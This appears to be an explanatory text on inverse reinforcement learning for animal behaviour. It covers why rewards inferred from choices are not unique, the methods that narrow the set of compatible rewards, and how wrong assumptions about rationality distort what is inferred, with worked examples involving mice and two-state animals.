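Suppose an animal lives in two places, A and B. In A it moves to B with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. In B it stays or moves to A with probability 0.5 each. The temperature is 1, γ is 0.9 and each action has a certain result. The table gives two members of the family, both with f(A) = 0:

| Action | Probability | Reward if f(B) = 0 | Reward if f(B) = 2 |
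|---|---|---|---|
| In A, move to B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| In A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| In B, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| In B, move to A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.31 |

For example, the reward for moving from A when f(B) = 2 is ln 0.8 + 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.02. Both sets of rewards produce exactly the same policy, but the order of the two rewards in A is reversed.

If f(B) = 0, moving from A is more rewarding than staying, and the animal's prospects afterwards are equally good in either place. Once f(B) exceeds 1.54, staying in A is more rewarding than moving. At f(B) = 2, for example, the animal makes the trip only because B is a better place to be. The even split in B also has more than one explanation. Moving and staying could be equally rewarding, but if f(B) = 2, the animal gets 1.80 more for moving, which exactly makes up for ending in the worse place.

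An analyst who read these rewards as likes and dislikes could therefore report either that the animal enjoys the trip to B or that it would rather avoid it. Comparing reward maps can be misleading for the same reason. The two sets of rewards predict identical choices, but their correlation across the four actions is only 0.08. A low correlation between an inferred map and a reference map, like those some researchers have computed for the labyrinth, does not necessarily mean that either map predicts behaviour badly.

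### Conclusions that survive

Some comparisons do not depend on f. Suppose the animal is in A and will be in B two steps later. It can stay for one step and then move, or move at once and stay in B. If f(B) = 0, the discounted rewards add up to −1.81 for waiting and −0.85 for moving at once. If f(B) = 2, they add up to −3.43 and −2.47. Moving at once is better by 0.96 in both cases. Changing f never changes the difference between two routes that share a starting point, an end point and a number of steps, because for a given f, the total discounted shaping reward along a route depends only on those three things.

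Changing f also leaves the ranking of whole policies unchanged, because it shifts every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount. With either set of rewards, an animal that started in A and always stayed there would collect −16.1 in total, while one that moved to B and remained there would collect −6.5. Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who assumes the right behavioural model will therefore recover the true ranking of policies for that environment. So we can infer from this animal's choices that settling in B is better for it than settling in A, but not whether it likes the journey.

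### Temperature, discount factor and rare choices

The example took λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 as given, but an analyst rarely knows either. An error in the temperature λ is less serious than an error in the discount factor γ. It rescales the part of the reward that comes from ln π, and Skalse and Abate show that this does not change the ranking of policies. However, it can change the order of the rewards for single actions. The reward for moving from A minus the reward for staying is 1.39λ − 0.9f(B). If the analyst knew that f(B) was 2, this difference would be −0.41 at λ = 1 and +0.97 at λ = 2.

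The discount factor, γ, affects how the analyst divides Q between immediate reward and future value. If γ is 0, whatever the animal does more often in a state must be more rewarding there. An animal with γ = 0.9 may do something unpleasant 80 per cent of the time because of what follows. Each discount factor has its own family of compatible rewards, and a model with a free reward for every action can reproduce any softmax policy at any γ below 1. Rust could compare discount factors for Harold Zurcher only because he had restricted the form of the costs. Rawat and Rust note that economists often treat the discount factor as known in advance.

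These results also assume that the analyst knows the policy, but a recording gives only estimates of it. The estimates are worst for the choices an animal rarely makes. For example, if a mouse takes a turn with probability 0.02, it has a 36 per cent chance of never taking it in 50 visits to the junction. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability, the inferred reward differs by about 0.7 between a mouse that takes the turn once in 50 visits and one that takes it twice.

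Recorded behaviour gives no information about the choices an animal would make in places it never reaches. A mouse might avoid one arm of a maze because the arm itself is unpleasant or because the passage leading to it is. If the analyst's model includes rewards for actions inside the arm, the recording doesn't directly limit how those rewards compare with one another. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the animal visits every state repeatedly, which is much easier to arrange in a simulation than in a laboratory.

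### What maximum entropy chooses

Maximum-entropy IRL selects a distribution over behaviour, not a reward function, so the single set of weights it usually returns may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. In the three-path maze, only one weight produced the selected distribution because there was only one feature. When every action in every state has its own weight, the whole family of rewards still produces the same distribution.

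The log-likelihood then has a level ridge instead of a single peak. Moving along the ridge changes f but not the predicted choices, so the final answer depends on where the search started. In the two-state example, a search that starts with every reward at zero ends at these values:

| Action | Reward found by the search |
|---|---|
| In A, move to B | 0.37 |
| In A, stay | −0.82 |
| In B, stay | 0.12 |
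| In B, move to A | 0.32 |

These values have the smallest sum of squares in the family, and a slight penalty on large weights would select almost the same ones. The animal's behaviour doesn't support them any more than the others, though choosing small rewards may be a sensible convention.

A different algorithm can return a different reward function. Cao and colleagues analysed a version of guided cost learning, which adapts maximum-entropy IRL to problems with too many paths to list. If the reward can change over time, this method can fit the recordings perfectly by returning Q(s,a) − V(s), up to a constant at each step. This is the trivial estimate again, which looks like an immediate reward but includes the animal's expectations about the future.

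In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) note that adding entropy to the animal's objective makes the policy unique for a given reward, but does not make the reward unique for a given policy. They use a least-squares rule to choose one of the rewards that would produce the policy, and describe it as a standard representative. Such a rule lets two laboratories with the same data report the same reward, but it doesn't make that reward more likely to be what the animal wants.

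### Predicting behaviour in a new maze

Every reward function in the family gives the same probability to every choice in the original maze, so testing a model on held-out runs from that maze, as the labyrinth studies did, cannot show which one is right. The differences matter once the environment changes. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that predicting behaviour in a new environment requires knowing the specific rewards an agent faces, not just rewards that fit its observed behaviour.

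Some changes to the rewards do not make the predictions disagree. If an experimenter adds a bonus of 1 for staying in A and changes nothing else, the two sets of rewards in the two-state example still differ only by potential shaping, so both predict that the animal will stay in A 46 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. The experimenter must know how large the bonus is on the model's scale, which depends on the temperature. Doubling the existing reward for moving from A is riskier, because it would change −0.22 to −0.45 in one set and −2.02 to −4.05 in the other. Rawat and Rust cite economic research showing that some predictions of this kind are reliable even when the reward is only partly identifiable.

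A change in the animal's patience can expose the difference between the reward functions. Suppose hunger lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the rewards. If f(B) was 0, the predicted choices stay the same, because the animal's future was equally good in both places. If f(B) was 2, the probability of moving from A falls from 80 to 67 per cent, and that of moving from B rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

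Changing the maze can have a larger effect. Suppose the animal gets from A to B by pushing through a door, which the experimenter then locks. Pushing now leaves the animal in A, just as staying does, so only the immediate rewards matter. Once the animal has learned this, the rewards with f(B) = 0 predict that it will still push 80 per cent of the time. The rewards with f(B) = 2 predict 40 per cent, because under them the animal was pushing only to reach B.

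The model could instead make the reward for pushing depend on where the animal ends up. If f(B) = 2, the reward could be −2.02 when the animal ends up in B and −0.22 when it ends up in A, and the model would then predict 80 per cent after all. Ng, Harada and Russell studied this kind of shaping, which depends on the actual next state and is safe under any change to the maze. But no push left the animal in A during the original recording, so the choices give no evidence for −0.22 over any other number.

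Skalse and Abate consider rewards that can depend on the next state. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, the reward functions that explain the same behaviour in the original environment always include two whose distance in the new environment is 1, or as close to 1 as one likes. Those two rank the policies in almost opposite orders. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

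Even a very small change in the environment can make compatible reward functions predict different behaviour. Suppose the door originally opens on 99 per cent of pushes and jams on the rest. We can take any compatible reward function, subtract 100 from the reward for pushing when the door opens, and add 9,900 when it jams. The average reward for pushing changes by 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 9,900 = 0, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. If the hinge then wears and the door opens on only 98 per cent of pushes, the average change becomes +100, and the model predicts that the animal will do almost nothing in A but push.

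This example is a worst case and doesn't predict how badly a typical study will go wrong, since no biologist would propose a reward of 9,900 for a jammed door. But the recorded choices cannot rule out such a reward, so the analyst has to exclude it by assumption, such as by limiting the size of the rewards or what they can depend on.

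## What can narrow the set of possible rewards?

An analyst can narrow the set of rewards compatible with an animal's behaviour by recording the animal under different conditions, but not by recording more of the same choices in the same environment. Assuming something about the form of the reward can also narrow the set. If neither approach is possible, the analyst can use a rule to pick one reward from the set, but the rule gives no reason to believe that reward is the correct one.

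### A second discount factor

The animal that lives in A and B has four unknown rewards, for staying in A, leaving A, staying in B and leaving B. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it moves from A 80 per cent of the time and from B 50 per cent. These two percentages put two constraints on the four rewards, so two quantities remain free. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is f(B), which measures how much better the animal's prospects are in B than in A.

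Cao and colleagues proved that a second policy can remove all of this freedom except the constant. The animal must have the same rewards both times, but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. The formula for compatible rewards then has to give the same answer under both conditions, 1 and 2:

λ ln π₁(a|s) + f₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) f₁(s′) = λ ln π₂(a|s) + f₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) f₂(s′)

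Each action in each state gives one equation, so the example has four. The unknowns are the values of f₁ and f₂ in A and B. Apart from the free constant, this leaves three quantities to find, one fewer than the number of equations.

At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, unchanged choices would mean that f(B) is 0, while moving 67 per cent of the time from both places would mean that it is 2. Cao and colleagues tried this on their simulated agent, using its policies at discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. They consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error.

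The spare equation tests whether a single reward function can explain both policies. In the example, it requires the odds of moving from A multiplied by the odds of moving from B to equal 4 at every discount factor. The product is 4 × 1 at 0.9 and 2 × 2 at 0.5, so the policies meet this requirement. If the animal had moved 75 per cent of the time from both places, the product would have been 9, and no single reward function could have explained both policies.

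The data can pass the check even if the animal's wants have changed. Suppose f(B) is really 0, and the experimenter lowers the discount factor by making the animal hungry. If hunger also takes 1.6 off the reward for anything the animal does in B, the animal will move 67 per cent of the time from both places. The product is 4, so the analyst will accept the data and wrongly conclude that f(B) is 2. The new discount factor can always account for a change in how much the animal likes each place, as long as the change is the same for every action there. A larger maze has more spare equations, but they can't be used to detect such a change when the discount factor is the only thing the experimenter means to vary. Hunger could easily cause this kind of change, so it is a poor way to vary patience.

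A better way to change the effective discount factor might be to end trials at random. If every step has a 4 in 9 chance of being the last, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, and the animal has no obvious reason to want different things. The animal must learn how often trials end, though, and the analyst still has to know its original discount factor.

A fixed deadline can also narrow the set. On the last step of a trial there are no later rewards to consider, so the animal's choice depends only on the immediate rewards, provided that it doesn't care where it finishes. An animal with f(B) = 0 would move from A on 80 per cent of last steps, and one with f(B) = 2 on 40 per cent. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and others, give conditions under which such trials determine the reward up to a constant. The subject has to know how many steps remain, which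 a person can be told but a mouse would have to track by counting.

The two conditions also have to differ enough. If the discount factor fell only to 0.85, an animal with f(B) = 2 would move from A 79 per cent of the time and from B 52 per cent of the time. If f(B) were 0, those figures would be 80 and 50 per cent. The two-point difference in B would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,500 choices there.

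The method fails altogether in some mazes. In a branching maze without loops, where every move leads to a neighbouring junction, a mouse alternates between junctions at odd and even distances from the entrance. It would receive a bonus for being at the even ones on every second step whatever it did, so the bonus could not be inferred from its choices at any discount factor. Letting the mouse stay put at just one junction solves this problem.

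### A second environment

Changing the maze can narrow the possible rewards more directly. If the door between A and B were locked, a push rate of 40 per cent would show that f(B) is about 2, provided that pushing a locked door is as pleasant or unpleasant as pushing one that opens.

One door is enough for two states, but a maze with 60 junctions has 59 free quantities besides the constant. Closing a single passage removes at most one of them, because the equations for all the other moves stay the same, so the experimenter has to make changes throughout the maze.

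Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple test for whether two environments differ enough. They write the equations as a matrix and count how many are independent. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this number is twice the number of states, minus one. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an experimenter could test a design before putting any animal in the maze. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments they tried passed. So did two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went astray, a change that affects every square.

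The layout of a single environment also affects how many rewards remain possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same features in different arrangements. Lessons in one grid lead to a reward that works in both, but lessons in the other leave too many rewards possible.

Rolland and colleagues mostly consider several agents that share a reward function, but they point out that one agent in a changing environment would also work. Using a single agent is more plausible for animals, since two mice may want different things. However, a mouse needs time to learn each new layout, and what it wants may change in the meantime. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that the reward remains undetermined in places the mouse never visits.

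No number of environments will help if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues give the weather as an example. In a laboratory, it could be lights on a timer. A mouse that enjoys the light gets the same enjoyment from it whatever it does, so we cannot infer from its choices how much it likes light.

This gap often doesn't affect predictions. Rolland and colleagues proved that if watching an agent in a new environment could not narrow the set of rewards any further, all the remaining rewards predict the same behaviour there. They illustrated this with a simulated grid in which wind pushed the agent. Observing four agents under different winds did not identify the reward, but it was enough to predict the best policy under a new pattern of wind.

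### Assumptions about the reward

Researchers can also narrow the set without new data by assuming that the reward has a simple form. Most often they assume that it depends on the state alone, as in the labyrinth maps that give each node a single number. The animal then has no preference between actions except for where they lead, so the odds of ending up in B rather than A should be the same from either place. In the example the odds are 4 to 1 from A and 1 to 1 from B, so no such reward function can produce this policy. With 50 visits to each place, the difference between an 80 and a 50 per cent chance of ending up in B would be more than three standard errors, so even a short recording could refute the assumption.

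A reward that depends only on the state fails here because it cannot represent a liking for moving, which this animal seems to have. In every compatible reward function, the advantage of moving over staying, summed over the two places, is ln 4, or about 1.39. A state-only reward could not represent effort or inertia either.

If the animal had stayed in B 80 per cent of the time, the odds would have been 4 from both places. The assumption would then have given a definite answer from a single policy, with each step in B worth 1.54 more than a step in A. Cao and colleagues show exactly when this works, and clarify an earlier condition by Fu and colleagues that was ambiguous about the role of actions. The approach fails in the branching maze, where the bonus for even junctions depends only on the state. Passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption is true, because other members of the family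 still fit the behaviour equally well.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features can narrow the set further. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons it can't control. Without restrictions, the firm's reward is not identifiable. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the three weights exactly from two firms facing different amounts of variation. This ruled out even adding a constant to the reward, because a constant can't be written as a weighted sum of these features. But the researchers had built the firm's reward from the same three features, and a biologist can't be sure of having chosen the right ones. Belomestny and colleagues suggest finding the compatible reward closest to a weighted sum of the chosen features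 and measuring the gap between them. A large gap would show that the list of features is incomplete.

Rewards that change over time need stronger assumptions, since each time step adds its own ambiguity. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward function that switches least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and extends each interval as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches.

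The method needs an enormous amount of data. In a grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps and five real switches, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded paths, it found fewer:

| Recorded paths | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The labyrinth studies had a few hundred runs. The algorithm needs a lot of data, partly because it estimates a separate policy for every square at every time step. A model that shared information across squares and time steps would need less. But when data are scarce, a method that favours few switches will tend to miss real changes of goal.

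Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward is always a mixture of the same few maps, without specifying the maps. A sequence of such rewards has low rank, so they searched for low-rank sequences. In their simulation, this recovered a home map and a water map well. However, many pairs of maps can produce the same mixtures, so they used the true maps to decide which pair to display. A biologist without the true maps could learn how many there are, but would still have to choose between possible pairs, such as "home" and "water" or their sum and difference.

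### Conventions

An analyst without further evidence can still use a rule to choose one reward function to report. Belomestny and colleagues' least-squares rule picks the compatible reward with the smallest average square, giving more weight to actions that the animal takes more often. They proved that an analyst can estimate this reward more accurately as the recording gets longer.

Economists often use an anchor action, whose reward they fix at zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof that this leaves only one compatible reward function. If staying is the anchor in the example, its value equations are V(A) = 0.9V(A) − ln 0.2 and V(B) = 0.9V(B) − ln 0.5. These give V(A) = 16.1 and V(B) = 6.9, and the other rewards follow. The table compares the conventions and shows how often each reward function predicts that the animal will push the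 locked door:

| Convention | Move from A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Move from B | Pushes on the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weighted squares | 0.16 | −1.01 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 76% |
| Moving is worth 0 | 0 | −1.16 | −0.22 | 0 | 76% |
| Staying is worth 0 | 9.63 | 0 | 0 | −8.25 | Over 99.9% |

The lecture note calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it can accommodate any preferences. This is true of the recorded behaviour, which all three rows reproduce exactly. But setting the reward for staying to zero in both places also assumes that A and B are equally pleasant places to stay, and the prediction for the locked door depends on that assumption. The agreement between the first two rows isn't evidence for either, since an animal with f(B) = 2 would push only 40 per cent of the time. An anchor is much more useful when the analyst has independent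 evidence of what the action is worth.

A Bayesian prior is a similar convention, but it has the advantage of showing how much remains uncertain. If the analyst gives each of the four rewards an independent bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then even with unlimited data from the original environment, the posterior probability that staying in A is more rewarding than moving is 4 per cent. Changing only the prior's standard deviation, from 1 to 3, raises that probability to 28 per cent. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes using an average of the compatible rewards, which also depends on how one weights them.

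### Checking the answer

Researchers usually test IRL methods on simulated agents, because they know those agents' rewards. Wu and colleagues placed two rewards in a grid of 25 squares, imitating an arena with two reward ports, and gave each method ten demonstrations. Their method found both rewards and identified one as varying at random. Bayesian IRL recovered the average rewards reasonably well but also assigned high rewards to a corner that had none. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* also starts with simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, and then studies mice.

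Tests on simulated agents are useful for exposing faulty algorithms, but they are less informative about animals because the simulated agent usually follows the choice rule that the method assumes.

In experiments with real subjects, the researcher can set a reward and check whether the method recovers it. This is a limited test, because the subject may have other aims or make mistakes, as people did with the Tower of Hanoi. Adding a known bonus also doesn't help to choose between rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, since they all predict the same response to the bonus.

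Prediction in changed surroundings is a harder test. Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered ones. One had barriers, and the other had "sticky" squares where any move failed 80 per cent of the time. The table gives each prediction's log-likelihood, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Basis of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
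|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank reward did almost as well as the true one. More surprisingly, in the grid with barriers, both older IRL methods did worse than assuming that the agent would behave as before. Elsewhere in the study, dynamic IRL used much less data because it could not handle as much, so its ranking may be unfair. Even so, the agent's old policy is a sensible baseline for any test of this kind.

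The equivalent test for a mouse would be to infer its rewards in one maze, move several barriers, and write down the predicted turns before watching what it does. The prediction should at least be more accurate than one based on how often the mouse made each turn before the barriers moved. Even if it is, the result counts only against rewards that fit the mouse's earlier behaviour but predicted different turns in the changed maze.

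## How does a wrong assumption about rationality distort the inferred reward?

An animal can have a small reward after one step or a large one after four, and it chooses each half the time. Under softmax choice, an even split means the two options have equal value, so γ times the small reward equals γ⁴ times the large one, where γ is the animal's discount factor. The large reward is therefore worth 1/γ³ times as much as the small one, or 8 times as much if γ is 0.5. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 will infer a ratio of only 1.37 from the same choices.

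The analyst has mistaken impatience for a lack of interest in the large reward. Both discount factors fit the even split exactly, so the mistake won't show until the experiment changes. Suppose the experimenter delivers both rewards after one step. If the small reward is worth 1 and the temperature is 1, the animal will take the large reward 97 per cent of the time, but the analyst's model predicts 58 per cent.

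### What the standard model assumes

The discount factor is only one of the things that an analyst takes for granted in the usual softmax models:

- The analyst knows the transition probabilities.
- The animal's own beliefs about them are correct.
- The animal discounts the future by the same factor at every step.
- It plans all the way to the end of the task.
- Its mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

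Wrongly assuming that an animal's beliefs are correct can halve the reward inferred from its choices. Suppose the left spout always gives sugar water and the right one always gives plain water, but a mouse believes that the left spout works only half the time. If it chooses the spouts equally often, it must value sugar water twice as much as plain water. An analyst who assumes that its beliefs are correct will conclude that it values them equally. The same error arises if the left spout really does fail half the time and the mouse knows this but the analyst doesn't.

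Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, rather than by a fixed factor per step. In a simple version, a reward r after d steps is worth r/(1 + d). A reward of 2.5 after four steps then has the same value as a reward of 1 after one step. If both arrive ten steps later, the larger reward is worth twice as much as the smaller one. An analyst who assumed a fixed discount factor would expect the two to remain equal, and so would have to conclude that the person had come to like the larger reward more.

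Short-sighted planning can hide a preference altogether. A mouse that looks only two steps ahead will ignore water three steps away, so it will seem not to care about water.

A softmax model assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. At a temperature of 1, it predicts that the worse of two options will be chosen 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 5. But a mouse may also make mistakes at a rate that doesn't depend on the reward. If it is distracted on one trial in five, turns at random on those trials and otherwise always goes to the water, it will go the wrong way 10 per cent of the time whether the spout gives one drop or ten. The inferred difference in value is then ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in both cases, so ten drops appear to be worth no more than one.

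### Options that the animal never considered

The standard model also assumes that the animal chose from the options the analyst has in mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper bag with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

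The same thing can happen with Harold Zurcher's buses. If the workshop had no free bay in some months, he could not replace an engine then, however worn it was. A model that assumes he could have will overstate what a replacement cost him.

Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem on four grids of 400 squares, where a traveller wanted to reach a goal quickly and avoid lava. The traveller took the best path from its own set of options, and an observer inferred the traveller's reward function while assuming a different set. The researchers left out cases in which the traveller took a path that the observer thought impossible, since the observer would then know that something was wrong. For each kind of error they tried 24 random pairs of sets. They measured how much reward someone would lose by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the one based on the right set:

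| Did the traveller consider the best path? | The observer's set, compared with the traveller's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some paths missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some paths missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The first two losses are exact opposites because swapping the traveller's set with the observer's turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the traveller would take the same path from either set, and the observer is equally likely to err in each direction, the average loss is zero. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the observer would do. The average in the last row is large because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

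In these disasters, the observer inferred the opposite of what the traveller wanted. For example, a mouse might know two routes to water, one of 10 steps and one of 12, and always take the shorter. The analyst doesn't know about the 12-step route, but can see two others, of 4 and 6 steps, that the mouse has never found. The mouse always takes the longest route the analyst knows about, so it seems to enjoy walking. If the analyst assumes softmax choice over whole routes, the best-fitting reward per step grows without limit. Adding the 12-step route lowers the estimate to about 0.23 per step, but the mouse still seems to enjoy walking.

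Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. Their evidence is limited, because they drew most of the option sets at random and real animals don't overlook options at random. They tested one bias that was more natural, in which the traveller considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". In that grid, the traveller would have done better to avoid the lava and never reach the goal. The observer assumed that the traveller had considered and rejected this possibility, and inferred a badly wrong reward function.

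### Can behaviour show which assumption is right?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst can never infer both the reward and the behavioural model, which they call a "planner", from behaviour alone. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

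Many pairs are compatible with anything a thirsty mouse does, including these three:

- The mouse is a perfect planner, and its reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
- The mouse always does the opposite of what it wants, and its reward is −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
- The mouse wants nothing, so its reward is always 0, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

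The planner in the last pair would fit the behaviour equally well with any other reward function, so behaviour can't rule any out unless the analyst assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever someone does on the mouse's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Changing the maze can narrow the set of rewards when the analyst knows the planner, but it can't separate these three planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all three pairs reproduce that behaviour exactly.

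### Does the simplest explanation win?

One might object that these pairs are absurd and that a sensible scientist would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and then make two claims.

The first is that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Any compatible pair produces the policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. By similar reasoning, if a sensible planner and reward fit the behaviour, then reversing both gives a pair of similar complexity. For example, if the original pair describes a mouse that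 seeks water, the reversed pair describes a mouse that hates water and always acts against its own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this claim for any programming language in which the necessary steps are short. They acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible program and every other pair a very long one. Ordinary languages aren't like that, but programs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ slightly in length. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. A difference of ten digits, which is tiny for a program, then makes one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another. Simplicity might therefore favour the explanation that the mouse seeks water over the explanation that it works against itself, because the second needs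 two extra minus signs. But this preference depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with mice.

Their second claim, which they present as a conjecture, is that the right pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this with examples from psychology. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and can be argued into changing their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division into planner and reward contains many arbitrary choices that the policy does not determine.

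This is the weaker part of the argument. A mouse's brain could contain a definite planning process and a definite value for water even if people's judgements about rationality are complicated and arbitrary. The shortest program for the mouse's behaviour might then apply that planning process to that value, which would make the right pair one of the simplest.

Even so, simplicity would not pick it out. We could describe the same short program as a planner that ignores its reward and does "what a slightly erratic mouse would do if water were worth 1". With a reward of zero, this description makes the same predictions and is only a few words longer. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the conjecture. A compact program can be good evidence that the behaviour comes from a calculation involving a value for water, but it doesn't show whether that value is what the mouse wants or just part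 of how the mouse plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three listed above, but an analyst could get around this by using one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Evidence from outside the recording

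Scientists know more about an animal or person than one record of its choices shows. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how this extra knowledge can help. Alice holds a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain her choice.

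Knowing how Alice reached her decision could settle whether she wanted to win or lose. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's manner and called because it was below one half, she wanted to lose. But an observer would have to know which process in her brain represents the chance of winning, and nothing in the brain marks it as such.

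It would also help to watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that it relies on assumptions about people that we make without noticing. If Alice knowingly loses, she could still want money and always act against her own wishes. We reject that explanation because of what we already believe about people.

They call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and regard their result as a reason to look for good ones. Biologists have some plausible candidates. Mice that systematically avoided what they needed would not have survived long, so we can reasonably assume that a thirsty mouse values water. Evolution is a less reliable guide to finer questions, such as how much a mouse likes exploring. Armstrong and Mindermann object to a similar idea for people, because human goals are certainly not the same as what evolution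 selects for.

### Harmless and harmful errors

No one seriously proposes that mice hate water, and the more common danger is a behavioural model that is roughly right but wrong in detail. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. In their set-up, the animal's policy comes from its true reward function by one rule, while the analyst assumes another rule and finds a reward function that fits. They first asked whether the inferred reward function is certain to have the same best policies as the true one, and then whether it is certain to rank all policies in the same order:

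| Assumed model | When are the best policies certain to be right? | When is the whole ranking certain to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Never, if the model is wrong at all | Never |
| Softmax with an ordinary maximum | If the animal takes the best actions most often and never completely avoids the others | If only the temperature is wrong |
| Causal entropy with soft values | No simple condition | If only the temperature is wrong |

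Assuming softmax choice with an ordinary maximum distorts the inferred reward least when the assumption is wrong. For example, a mouse might choose among three spouts worth 3, 2 and 0, using the best one 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. This isn't softmax choice, because a softmax chooser would use the second spout more often than the third. An analyst who assumes softmax will still identify the best spout, but will wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good.

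Confusing the two softmax models can distort the inferred reward. If an animal follows soft values but the analyst assumes an ordinary maximum, the analyst will mistake the effect of extra options for a reward, as in the example of three equally good routes. This effect can outweigh a real reward. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, an animal that follows soft values will choose a passage with five empty dead ends over one with a reward of 1 about 65 per cent of the time. The labyrinth studies used both rules on the same mice, though at most one of the rules can be exactly correct.

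An incorrect discount factor or transition probability can change which policy appears best in all three models. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that there is no such guarantee. On the paper's scale from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite ranking), almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, an analyst using any of the standard models cannot be sure that the inferred reward function is closer than 0.5 to the true one.

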